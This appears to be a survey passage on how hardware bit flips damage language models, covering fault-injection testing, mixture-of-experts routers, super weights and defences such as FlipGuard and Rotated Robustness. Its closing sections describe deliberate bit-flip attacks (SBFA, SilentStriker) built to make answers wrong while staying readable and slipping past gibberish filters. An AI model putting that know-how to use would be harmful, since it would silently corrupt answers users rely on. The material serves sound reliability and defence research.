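Comparing outputs with those of an undamaged copy can also suggest damage where there is none. Servers process requests in batches, and changing which requests shared a batch altered 11% of the MBPP+ answers with no bit flipped, nearly as many as the flip altered. None of the answers altered by batching became wrong.

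Some flips caused harm that accuracy scores don't measure. The shared instructions required the model to refuse medical questions. After 11 of 30 flips of the highest fraction bit, the model refused as instructed but then made a medical claim. All of these failures occurred on two of the 100 test requests, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem would be in practice.

### Mixture-of-experts models

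A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A corrupted weight in one expert does not affect tokens that the router sends elsewhere. Huang and colleagues compared the Phi model with a 41.9-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model from the same series, which activated only 20% to 30% of its experts on the two tasks they used.

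Corrupting a weight while the model was reading the prompt lowered the ordinary Phi's score by 2.3 points on BoolQ and 1.4 on ARC, and the mixture-of-experts version's by 1.5 and 0.7. Neither version was consistently better at handling brief errors in intermediate results. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts, because the mixture-of-experts version also has 11 times as many weights. Its advantage may also be smaller over a long period of use, since other questions will activate other experts, including the damaged one. The model might then fail on some subjects and work normally on the rest.

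The router is more fragile because it makes a choice instead of just contributing to a sum. It scores every expert and selects the highest few, so a small change can replace one expert with another. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) studied this with rounding errors from a 4-bit attention cache instead of bit flips. In OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, changed expert choices accounted for about 31% of the damage. Close router scores helped predict when a choice would change, but predicted no better than chance whether the change would do harm.

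Many expert replacements change the output only slightly. In *HDA-MoE* (2026), replacing a selected expert with a lower-ranked one left the experts' combined output pointing in nearly the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.949, where 1 means identical. That average excludes the top-ranked expert, whose replacement had a larger effect.

A large error in a router weight can determine whether the model uses a particular expert. Suppose one weight in an expert's score becomes 32,768. The score then depends almost entirely on the input number that this weight multiplies. When that number is clearly positive, the expert gets nearly all the influence, and when it is clearly negative, the model never picks that expert. Huang and colleagues report that a single error in the router can severely reduce performance, though they give no figures. Random weight flips would rarely hit the router,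 because it holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

### How the damage appears in the text

Huang and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault. These are the two main languages in its training data, so at many points in an English answer, a Chinese token may be nearly as probable as the English one. Once the model has produced a Chinese token, it continues from text that includes Chinese.

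Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, saw the same mixing of languages when they corrupted many weights at once. They sorted damaged answers into four groups: faulty reasoning in good grammar, mixed languages, answers that stop too early, and malformed or repeated tokens. In mathematics, light damage mostly led to faulty reasoning. Mixed languages and early stops appeared as the damage increased, and malformed tokens were the main failure at the highest rates of corruption. One wrong token is enough to cut an answer short, because the model stops as soon as the end-of-text token has the highest score.

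In programming tasks, faulty reasoning was the main failure up to an error rate of one bit in a billion, or about 112 flips in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. Above that rate, every damaged answer consisted of malformed tokens.

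## Testing how much random damage a model tolerates

A fault-injection test deliberately damages a model, runs it and compares the results with those of an undamaged copy. The tester has to choose the fault, the part of the model to damage, the task, how the program picks each token, the number of trials and the definition of failure. These choices can greatly change how much damage a model appears to tolerate. In one study, a random fault lowered language models' scores by about 2% on average. In another, a single flipped bit crashed the program or changed its output in more than one run in five.

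The first figure comes from Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, who injected more than 13 million faults. The second comes from Chai and colleagues, who flipped bits during a GPU's calculations. In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) damaged models far more heavily and then tried to make them more robust.

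| Study | Injected fault | Largest model | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One or two flipped bits in a layer's result, or two in a weight | 32 billion weights | Score as a share of the undamaged model's score |
| Chen, Tan and colleagues | Flipped bits in 0.1% to 10% of the model's numbers | 3 billion weights | Accuracy or perplexity |
| Chai and colleagues | One to eight flipped bits in the operands of GPU instructions | 3.2 billion weights | Share of runs that crash or change |

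### Choosing the fault

A tester can flip a fixed number of bits or damage a fixed share of the weights, and the two methods can rank the same components differently. Chen, Tan and colleagues tried both on GPT-2, an early language model, using SST-2, a test of whether a film review is positive or negative. When they damaged the same percentage of each kind of layer, normalisation was the least affected. When they flipped the same number of bits in each, it was one of the more sensitive parts. The undamaged model's accuracy was 92.73%, and the flips lowered it by this many percentage points:

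| Damaged part | 1 flip | 10 flips | 100 flips | 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0.06 | 0.71 | 2.17 | 4.39 |
| Attention | 0 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 2.28 |
| Feed-forward | 0 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation | 0 | 0.05 | 1.08 | 3.30 |

The rankings differ because the components differ in size. In the version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the embedding tables hold about 39 million and the normalisation layers only 38,400, so damaging 1% corrupts about 390,000 weights in the embedding tables and 384 in the normalisation layers. Damaging the same percentage of each component imitates random memory errors, which hit large tensors more often. Applying the same number of flips to each one instead measures how much harm each hit does.

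The fault should also match the hardware. Sun and colleagues assumed that a server's memory has ECC, which repairs single flipped bits, so they tested memory faults by flipping two bits in the same weight. They restored the weight after each run. They imitated processor errors by flipping one or two bits in a layer's result at one step of the answer. The memory faults did more harm. A wrong weight distorts one number in the vector of every token that passes through the layer, while a brief processor error starts in the vector of a single token.

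Both of these studies changed only the numbers in the network, never a memory address or a loop counter, so they can't show how often a processor error stops the program. Chai and colleagues used a tool that changes the contents of a GPU's registers just as an instruction reads them, so their faults could hit addresses too. This method is more realistic but slow. Their comparison of six tasks took about 800 hours, even though they used only one question or text passage from each.

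### Choosing the place

Sun and colleagues damaged only the large matrices inside the transformer blocks, which do most of the calculation. They left out the embedding table, which Chen, Tan and colleagues found to be the most sensitive part, and the matrix that produces the token scores, which was the weakest component in Chai and colleagues' tests. The average loss of 2% might therefore underestimate the loss when damage can occur anywhere in the model.

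Quantised models raise a similar problem. When Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in a weight of Qwen2.5-7B, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions kept nearly all their accuracy, while the bfloat16 version lost more. A test that also damages the shared scale factors could show the quantised versions losing more accuracy.

When testing a mixture-of-experts model, the tester has to decide whether to damage the router. In one test, Sun and colleagues damaged only router weights while the model translated German into English. The router chose different experts in 78.6% of runs, and at least one token of the translation changed in 47.4% of those, or about 37% of all runs. The translations scored only about 2% lower on two standard measures of similarity to a human translation.

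When they damaged the whole mixture-of-experts model instead, it did slightly worse than an ordinary model on multiple-choice questions and better on tasks that required it to write. They argue that reading a question sends many tokens through the damaged expert, and the error then disturbs the routers in later blocks, whereas each new token in a long answer has a good chance of avoiding that expert. Huang and colleagues, however, found that a mixture-of-experts model did slightly better on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The two groups tested different models and faults, so neither result settles which kind of model tolerates damage better on such questions.

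### How multiple-choice accuracy hides damage

In the multiple-choice tests that Sun and colleagues used, the program scores each option and takes the highest-scoring one as the answer, without the model writing any text. A small error rarely changes which option scores highest. Even a model so damaged that it would print one token forever still picks an option, and with four options it is right about a quarter of the time.

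Suppose an undamaged model answers 70% of the questions correctly and one damaged run in eight ends in collapse. The average accuracy is then

0.875 × 70% + 0.125 × 25% ≈ 64.4%

which is 8% below the original score. If the model has to write out the answer to a mathematics problem, a collapsed run almost never gets it right, and the loss is 12.5%. Someone reading the text would see nonsense in one run out of eight in both cases.

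On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Sun and colleagues found repeated or meaningless tokens in 13.28% of outputs after memory faults that flipped two bits in a bfloat16 weight. That rate may be accurate, because two random flips in a 16-bit number include the highest exponent bit with a probability of 2/16, or 12.5%. The figures are close enough that almost every hit on that bit may have ruined the answer. Brief errors in a layer's result led to such text in only about 1% of outputs.

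Their average losses, as a share of the undamaged model's score, fit this pattern:

| Task | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 2.28% |
| Multiple choice | 1.65% |
| Tasks with written answers | 3.2% |
| GSM8K alone | 3.85% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B with memory faults (the worst case) | 13.09% |

Scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, changed by an average of only 0.04%. Brief errors sometimes raised the score, so many answers can change while the average stays near zero, if some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A tester can detect these changes by also counting how many answers differ from the undamaged model's.

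Sun and colleagues conclude that faults do more harm on tasks that require more complex reasoning. In one of their examples, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign in the second step of a solution, and the model carried the mistake through to the final answer. But the same models tolerated faults better when they wrote out their reasoning than when prompted to give only the final number. Written reasoning contains more steps that can go wrong, but it also gives the model a chance to correct itself. The comparison somewhat favours written reasoning, because the researchers injected brief errors only during the reasoning, not the final answer.

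Chai and colleagues got the opposite result for mathematics. GSM8K was among their more robust tasks, and some models still answered correctly in 40% to 50% of runs with eight flips. On a passage from WikiText-2, which tests how well a model predicts text, GPT-2's success rate fell from 68.6% to below 10%. But they used a single GSM8K problem that each model reliably solved when undamaged. GPT-2 normally solves 1.14% of GSM8K problems, so its result comes from a problem it was unusually good at. Sun and colleagues used 100 problems and more capable models, which makes their conclusion about reasoning more convincing.

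### Choosing how the program picks tokens

Most fault-injection tests use greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the highest-scoring token. Huang and colleagues chose it because, unlike random sampling, it makes an undamaged model give the same output every time, so a tester can attribute a difference to the fault.

Greedy decoding can make a model look more fragile than beam search does. Beam search develops several candidate texts in parallel and chooses the one with the highest overall probability. A wrong token usually makes its candidate less probable, so beam search can choose one without the error. Sun and colleagues compared the two methods after brief two-bit errors. Beam search with six candidates clearly helped two models trained specifically for translation and summarization. For the general models, the differences weren't statistically significant. Using more than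 two candidates increased running time but added little protection.

Chatbots often pick tokens at random, weighted by their scores. To test a model in that mode, a tester can generate many answers to each question with the damaged and undamaged versions and compare how often each version is right. This takes many more runs.

### Deciding what counts as failure

Chai and colleagues counted any changed token as silent data corruption, even if the new wording was harmless. Sun and colleagues compared the final answer with the correct one, which can also overstate the harm. If the model gives the same wrong answer with and without the damage, this method still counts the run as silent data corruption. Some of the "subtly wrong" answers they report may therefore be mistakes the undamaged model would also make.

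A crash belongs in a separate category because the user can see it. Chai and colleagues fixed the position of the flipped bit in one experiment, with 500 runs for each position they tested:

| Flipped bit in a 32-bit register | Runs that crashed or had to stop | Runs with silently changed output |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits (0 to 12) | Mostly 10% to 20% | Below 1% |
| Middle bits (16 to 28) | 17% to 33% | 0.3% to 1.15% |
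| Bit 30, the highest exponent bit | 18% to 30% | Up to 24.2% |

Crashes are almost as likely at one position as at another, because an address needs all its bits to be right. The lowest bit even had an above-average crash rate of more than 26%, probably because flipping it makes an address odd, and a GPU can't read most numbers from an odd address. Silent errors come mainly from one bit. If that bit changes the output in 24% of runs and each of the other 31 does so in about 1%, the average for a random bit is

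(24% + 31 × 1%) / 32 ≈ 1.7%

Since 21.7% of single flips had some visible or silent effect, this gives a rough breakdown of 78% harmless, 20% crashed or stopped, and 1% to 2% silently wrong. Chai and colleagues also observed 200 silent errors after injecting 3,000 faults into each of six models, but their wording is ambiguous about how many faults the 200 errors came from. If they came from all 18,000, the rate is 1.1%, which supports the estimate. If they came from only 3,000, the rate is 6.7%, which doesn't fit their figures for individual bits.

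Crashes were therefore probably more than ten times as common as silent errors. This ratio applies to errors inside the processor, not to damaged weights, which rarely crash a program.

Faults in integer instructions mostly caused crashes, because GPUs use these instructions to compute memory addresses. Faults in floating-point instructions accounted for 59% of the silent errors.

### How performance falls as damage grows

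Chen, Tan and colleagues provide the most complete curve. They measured GPT-2's accuracy on SST-2 at four levels of damage, with and without their defence, FlipGuard:

| Share of numbers with a flipped bit | Accuracy without protection | Accuracy with FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81.31% | 85.92% |
| 1% | 75.61% | 80.58% |
| 5% | 66.31% | 76.56% |
| 10% | 60.81% | 74.12% |

The curve is steepest at the start but has no sudden drop. The first 0.1% of damage lowers the score by 11 points. The next 9.9% lowers it by about 20 more, which brings the unprotected model close to the 50% or so it would get by guessing.

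These losses are surprisingly mild. Damaging 1% of GPT-2's weights flips a bit in about 1.2 million of them. If each weight has 32 bits, about 39,000 of those flips hit the highest exponent bit. By the paper's count, all but 1,445 of the 124,439,808 weights are small enough for that flip to make them enormous. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that one such enormous weight is often enough to ruin an answer, yet GPT-2 had tens of thousands of them and still classified three out of four reviews correctly. Chen, Tan and colleagues don't explain why, so their figures are a weak basis for predicting how much damage another model can survive.

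FlipGuard has two parts. The first is extra training with random flips, in which the model tries to minimise

task error + λ × (difference between the damaged and undamaged outputs)

The number λ sets how much the second term counts. The second part keeps every weight between −2 and 2, so the highest exponent bit should always be 0. The program resets this bit to 0 before using each weight. If flipping this bit turns 0.02 into a number around 10³⁶, the reset restores exactly 0.02.

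At 1% damage, the reset alone raised GPT-2's accuracy only from 75.61% to 78.34%. If the highest exponent bit caused most of the accuracy loss, as the group's tests of bit positions indicate, the reset should have recovered much more. The reset doesn't protect intermediate results, which may explain part of the shortfall.

The full FlipGuard defence helped in all 18 combinations of model and task tested at 1% damage. For example, GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-103 rose from 40.45 to 92.64 without protection, but only to 56.29 with it. The accuracy of the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 on GSM8K fell from 44.41% to 32.35% without FlipGuard and to 38.84% with it. FlipGuard did better than five older defences in 15 of the 18 combinations. In the other three, it did slightly worse than NeuroPots, an older defence that adds decoy neurons to attract flips. In one test, FlipGuard made training 22% slower.

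Bit flips did more lasting harm during training than during use. With a flipped bit in 1% of all numbers, GPT-2's accuracy ended at 69.89% when the flips occurred during fine-tuning (additional training for a particular task) and 75.61% when they occurred only during use.

The GPU experiments also show a smooth rise in failures. If each flip independently has a 21.7% chance of causing a crash or a changed output, the chance that at least one of eight does so is

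1 − 0.783⁸ ≈ 85.9%

and Chai and colleagues measured 85.6%. The close match suggests that these models didn't have a reserve that eight flips used up. Each flip was simply another chance to hit a sensitive place.

Average accuracy can therefore fall smoothly even when individual copies of the model fail abruptly. An average of 75.6% on SST-2 could mean that every damaged copy scores about 75.6%, or that 60% of the copies still score 92.7% and the other 40% are guessing. Chen, Tan and colleagues give a range of ±1.65 points for this average. If that is the spread between damaged copies, the first explanation is more likely. Publishing each copy's score would show which explanation is correct.

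### Choosing the number of trials

Suppose a tester flips one random bit in each of 1,000 fresh copies of a model and none of them collapses. The true collapse rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no collapse in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 trials, the limit is about 0.3%. A model with 7 billion float16 weights has 7 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, so hundreds of millions of those bits could still be fatal.

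| Trials without a collapse | Highest plausible collapse rate | Bits that could still be fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.3 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 335 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3.4 million |
| 13 million | 0.000023% | 26,000 |

Average accuracy is even less informative about rare collapse. If 997 damaged copies score 80% and three score zero, the average is 79.76%. The 0.24-point loss would be too small to detect given the sampling error, which is about ±2.5 points for 1,000 independent answers at 80% accuracy. At the same rate, an operator with 10,000 copies of the model, each with one flipped bit, could expect 30 to collapse.

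Random tests are unlikely to find very rare weak points, such as the few weights that can each ruin a model if lost. If 1,000 bits in the whole model were fatal, a tester would need about 336 million random flips for a 95% chance of hitting at least one. Sun and colleagues managed about 2,700 injections per GPU hour. At that speed, the search would take one GPU around 14 years. Random damage would rarely hit those bits either, but an average from random tests doesn't measure what happens when it does.

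A tester can learn more from the same number of trials by concentrating on the bits most likely to cause harm. Of 1,000 random flips in float16 weights, about 62 hit the highest exponent bit. If none of those 62 causes a collapse, the collapse rate for that bit could be as high as 4.7%. If all 1,000 trials flip that bit and none causes a collapse, the limit falls to 0.3%. To estimate the effect of random flips, the tester then has to weight the result by 1/16 and also needs some trials on the other bits.

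Repeating a test on the same question adds less information than it appears to. Sun and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each multiple-choice or mathematics question, but each set had only 100 questions, so their results cover many fault locations and relatively few questions. A fault that matters only for a rare word or an unusual subject could go undetected in all 100,000 trials on one of these sets.

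### The largest models remain untested in these studies

None of the three studies covers the largest current models. Sun and colleagues had no access to closed models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, and their largest open model had 32 billion weights. Their mixture-of-experts model was a version of Llama 3.2 that a Hugging Face user had published. It had 18.4 billion weights and eight experts, two of which were active for each token, so results from it may not apply to much larger models with many more experts.

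The evidence on whether larger models tolerate more damage is mixed. Sun and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and robustness in five Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Chai and colleagues found that internal errors were over 40% less likely to affect the output in the larger GPT-2 and Qwen3 models than in the smaller ones, but about 15% more likely to do so in the larger Llama 3.2 model. Even if a large model tolerates each bit flip as well as a small one, it has more bits that can flip. At the same error rate per bit, a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would receive about 143 times as many flips as one with 7 billion.

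Real damage might also last longer than these tests. Sun and colleagues assumed one fault per answer and repaired it before the next run. On a server that doesn't reload its weights for weeks, a damaged weight could affect thousands of answers, and more flips could accumulate. An operator can test for this by leaving each injected fault in place through a long series of varied requests, using the server's number format and software.

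## Single weights whose loss can ruin a model

Random fault tests rarely hit the most important bits in a model, so some researchers look for those bits directly. They have found single weights whose loss turns a language model's output into nonsense. They have also found ordinary weights that have the same effect if one particular bit flips.

### One flipped bit in an image classifier

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped one bit at a time in the 32-bit weights of 19 image classifiers and called the result "graceless degradation". In most of the networks according to the abstract, and in all 19 according to the introduction, at least one flip destroyed more than 90% of the accuracy. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could cut accuracy by more than a tenth, for example from 90% to below 81%. In a typical network, 40% to 50% of the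 weights were vulnerable.

Testing every bit was practical only for the eight smallest networks. A full test of VGG16, which has 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days. For the five largest networks, Hong and colleagues tested only the highest exponent bit in a sample of 20,000 weights from each.

The vulnerable share is close to half because of the signs of the weights. Flipping the highest exponent bit makes a small weight enormous, whether it is positive or negative. But most of these networks used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so an enormous negative weight often did little more than set a neuron's output to zero. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in one network with a function that lets negative numbers through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%. Capping each neuron's output at 6 cut AlexNet's share from 47% to 3%. In networks that read digits,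 storing the weights in very few bits cut the share from 50% to between 1% and 2%.

A bit flip in almost any positive weight can ruin the model, because the number format allows the weight to become enormous. If half the weights have one harmful bit in 32, about one random flip in 64 is harmful. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. If those errors had been random flips in 32-bit weights, about 40 of them should have been harmful, so the earlier study presumably used a milder kind of error.

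### The super weight

Some language models depend on a few weights whose removal seriously harms them. Yu, Wang and colleagues call these super weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024). Setting one such weight to zero in Llama-7B, Meta's 2023 model, raised perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. According to a summary by Apple, where most of the researchers worked, removing thousands of other unusually large weights did only slight harm, even though some were larger than the super weight.

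A weight's effect depends on the number it multiplies. Llama-7B's super weight is in the down-projection of an early block, where it multiplies an input, one of 11,008, that is sometimes very large. If that input is 500 and the super weight is 2, their product is 1,000, while the other 11,007 products in the same sum might add up to less than 1. The residual connection adds this result, the "super activation", to the running total. The super activation then stays at the same position and nearly the same size through the later blocks, whatever the prompt.

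Normalisation then shrinks everything else in the vector, as it does after severe damage, but the intact model still works because this happens at only a few tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarises earlier findings that such activations occur mostly at the first token or at delimiters, such as punctuation marks. After normalisation, the vector for such a token is nearly the same in every text, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026).

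The later blocks can use that constant vector to absorb unneeded attention. When a token reads from earlier tokens, its attention shares have to add up to 100%, even if nothing earlier is relevant. Much of the unneeded attention goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. When a model has separate trainable parameters to absorb this attention, the huge activations don't form during training.

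Removing the super weight makes common words such as "the" much more probable and content words less probable, according to Apple. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post for the AI company Ceramic, Wesel (2025) reports that the intact Llama-7B completed "my favorite condiment is" with "mustard", but produced a string of punctuation and stray letters from several alphabets when its super weight was set to zero.

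It isn't clear that the model collapses because it loses its attention sink. Wesel notes that Yu and colleagues treat super weights and sinks as unrelated, while a later paper on mixture-of-experts models connects them. In Wesel's test on one such model, removing the super weights reduced attention to the first token.

### Do other models have super weights?

Apple's list of super weights covers nine models, with one to six in each. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models, and all five models collapsed.

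| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

After Subramanian and colleagues removed two of the four super weights that Apple lists for OLMo-7B, the model could no longer predict text but kept most of its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice scores can hide this kind of collapse, and the two remaining super weights may also have helped preserve the model's accuracy.

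Subramanian and colleagues found no effect in five other models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B, and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. But in those models they removed the largest weights, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that a large weight is usually not a super weight. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), accepted by the ICLR machine-learning conference, instead looked for unusually large activations and traced them back to the weights that produced them. Removing those weights made Llama-3.2-1B produce repetitive, uninformative text, which shows that the model does have super weights and that the replication missed them.

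The positions of these weights seem to be fixed in a trained model. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest activations every time. The next most consistent weight did so in only 63% of passages.

Moderate changes to important weights can also harm a model. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 100 such weights in OLMo-1B, its ARC-Easy accuracy fell to 25.3%. About a third of those weights changed by more than 10%, and none by more than 31%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64.2%.

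### Mixture-of-experts models and newer designs

Wesel tested four open mixture-of-experts models. All of them had large activations that pointed to possible super weights, but only Qwen3 lost the ability to write coherent text when he removed the suspected weights. Removing three of its roughly 30 billion weights, one in each of three experts, was enough. *Unveiling Super Experts* also reports that Qwen3's output became repetitive after removal of such weights.

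At normal settings, the damaged Qwen3 often gave an empty answer because it produced its end-of-message token immediately. Wesel had to raise the temperature to 2.0 to get other output, which consisted of repeated asterisks, digits or single words. The model still scored above chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

Wesel suggests that the other three models are safer because of how they were trained. Training normally penalises a router that sends too many tokens to the same expert. Most of the tested models apply this penalty to each small group of examples, but Qwen3 applies it across a much larger batch, which allows experts to specialise more and might make one of them indispensable. He didn't test this explanation, which would require expensive training runs. In the models that survived, some large activations remained after he removed the suspected weights, so weights he didn't examine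 may produce them.

His title, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, therefore claims more than four models can support. The design of the network may matter more than its age. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the huge activations appear abruptly within one layer, which is consistent with a single early weight being able to control them. The peer-reviewed *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) explains which tokens get these activations. Any matrix amplifies one input direction more than all others. When Wang et al. approximated the relevant parts of a model with a matrix, the tokens whose vectors became enormous were those aligned with this direction.

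Several changes to the design reduce these activations:

- *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that normalising each part's output as well as its input suppresses the huge activations. So does replacing normalisation with a function that limits large numbers. The attention sinks remain in both cases.
- Gated attention lets the model turn down the result of the attention part. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), it cut the largest activation in Pythia-410M, a small research model, from 17,536 to 378.
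- Attention residuals let later blocks choose how much of each earlier result to use, instead of receiving a plain running total. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) measured a fall in the average largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9.

A model without huge activations should depend less on any single weight, but these measurements don't prove that because they cover the size of the activations and not the effect of removing weights.

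### Fatal bits among random flips

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, found a different weakness while testing random damage. They used OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. Each bit in the model's linear layers, the large matrices inside its blocks, had a 0.03% chance of flipping. These layers hold about 85 million weights, so each trial flipped roughly

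85,000,000 × 8 × 0.0003 ≈ 204,000 bits.

Perplexity stayed near its normal value of about 25 in most of the 500 trials. It rose above 100 in 26 trials (5.2%), which Liu and Chen counted as catastrophic failures. The highest perplexity was 6,442.

Each of these failed trials had 204,000 flips, but a single flip can cause a collapse without the accumulated damage from the others. Liu and Chen found this by taking flips from representative failed trials and applying them individually to an intact model. One flip raised OPT-125M's perplexity from 25 to 2,480. They confirmed similar bits in two larger models. One flip raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5.18 to about 21,800, and another raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.13 to about 428,000.

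A large input can magnify the error in an 8-bit weight, even though the weight itself can't become enormous. In OPT-125M, all the fatal bits that Liu and Chen traced were in weights that multiply the same input number. That number reaches about 6, while the numbers around it mostly lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so an error in one of these weights does at least 30 times as much damage as the same error in a typical weight. The confirmed fatal bits in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were in weights that multiply the largest input to their layer.

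None of the three confirmed bits was in a down-projection, where Yu and colleagues found the super weights. The weights containing these bits may also be unimportant in the intact model. Setting a small weight to zero changes its value very little, while flipping its top bit changes the value by about half the format's range.

Liu and Chen repeated the test with 1,000 trials on each of four larger models. The last column shows the worst result with their defence:

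| Model | Average flips per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Worst perplexity | Worst with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 | 8.4 |

The two 7B models received almost the same number of flips, but Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times as often, so size alone is a poor predictor of this risk.

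### Spreading out the large inputs

The defence, also called Rotated Robustness, leaves the layer's calculation unchanged but spreads each large input over many positions. A layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W. Liu and Chen choose a matrix Q that rotates vectors without changing their length, and use

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

where Qᵀ, the transpose of Q, reverses the rotation. They compute QᵀW once and store it in place of the original weights. While the model runs, the program only has to rotate the inputs.

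For two inputs, the rotation turns (6, 0) into about (4.24, 4.24). Repeating this with more positions spreads the 6 over 512 numbers of about 0.27 each, close to the size of ordinary inputs. A weight with a flipped bit then has no unusually large input to multiply. The method mixes the largest inputs most thoroughly and the others less.

With this protection, none of the 4,000 trials on the four larger models failed. For three of those models, this is weak evidence of a lower failure rate, because only one or two trials in 1,000 had failed without the protection. The fall in the worst perplexity is stronger evidence that the protection works. An older rotation method designed to improve quantisation did equally well against random flips, so the benefit seems to come from rotation in general.

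The advantage of Rotated Robustness appeared when Liu and Chen chose the flips to do as much harm as possible. Without protection, the eight models passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With Rotated Robustness, OPT-125M lasted 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B lasted 99, while the other six were still below 100 after 100 flips. With the older rotation method, the three smallest models failed after fewer flips than with Rotated Robustness.

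On an Nvidia H200 graphics processor, the protected models took 5% to 14% longer to process a prompt and 0.5% to 10% longer to produce each token. They needed less than 0.6% more storage. The protection covers only the linear layers, so damage to the embedding table, the normalisation weights or the scale factors can still ruin the model.

The tests also included RADAR, an older defence that checks weights in groups of 512 and disables any group in which it detects damage. It failed in every trial. At this error rate, a group receives an average of 1.2 flips, so around 70% of the groups contain damage, and disabling that many did far more harm than the flips.

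### Damage without extreme values or nonsense

A program that checks only for unusually large weights can miss damage, as Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) show in *SBFA*. They considered only bit flips that kept the changed weight within the normal range of its layer. They tested seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on MMLU and on SST-2, the film-review test.

In bfloat16, a single bit flip reduced accuracy to 0% in all 14 combinations of model and test. When only the 8-bit integer weights could change, one flip reduced accuracy to below chance in 11 of the 14. Gemma was the most resistant, still scoring 43% on SST-2 after seven flips. Each accuracy figure comes from only 100 questions, but the effects are too large for that to matter much.

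An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the damaged models no longer gave valid answers. Some runs may also have ended in a numerical error, since an ordinary-looking weight can still lead to extreme results later in the calculation. With the same flips, two models that had lost all their accuracy on MMLU also scored 0% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, but kept 32% and 41% on ARC-Easy.

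In Llama-3.1-8B, many of the harmful bits were in an early down-projection, the kind of layer that holds super weights in other models. Guo and colleagues still found 18 harmful bits when they excluded that layer, so protecting one layer wouldn't have been enough. These models are all fairly recent and dense, meaning they have no separate experts, and they give little support to the idea that newer models are generally hard to break.

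The output doesn't have to be nonsense either. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, chose flips that made answers wrong but kept the text readable. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights after 50 flips. GenBFA is an earlier method that makes no attempt to preserve the text, and the readability score runs from 0 to 100:

| | GSM8K accuracy | Readability on GSM8K | Perplexity |
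|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 65.7% | 66.0 | 19.5 |
| SilentStriker | 7.6% | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| GenBFA | 0% | 0 | 550,000 |

When prompted for the tallest mountain in the world, the undamaged model output Mount Everest and the damaged model output Mauna Kea in Hawaii. A reader might take the damaged model's answer for an ordinary mistake, or even for a correct answer, because Mauna Kea is taller than Everest if measured from the sea floor.

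The text was less natural than the score in the table suggests. Another language model assigned the scores, and it was told to be lenient and ignore whether the text made sense. Perplexity tripled, and readability fell from 88 to 68 on a reading test. When asked to explain relativity, the damaged model produced a vague sentence about paragraphs being "a bit more complicated". Someone reading many answers would probably notice a problem, but a filter that looks only for gibberish might miss it.

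Accuracy dropped sharply within the first 20 bit flips, then changed little up to 60. Deliberately chosen changes can also alter which requests a model carries out.

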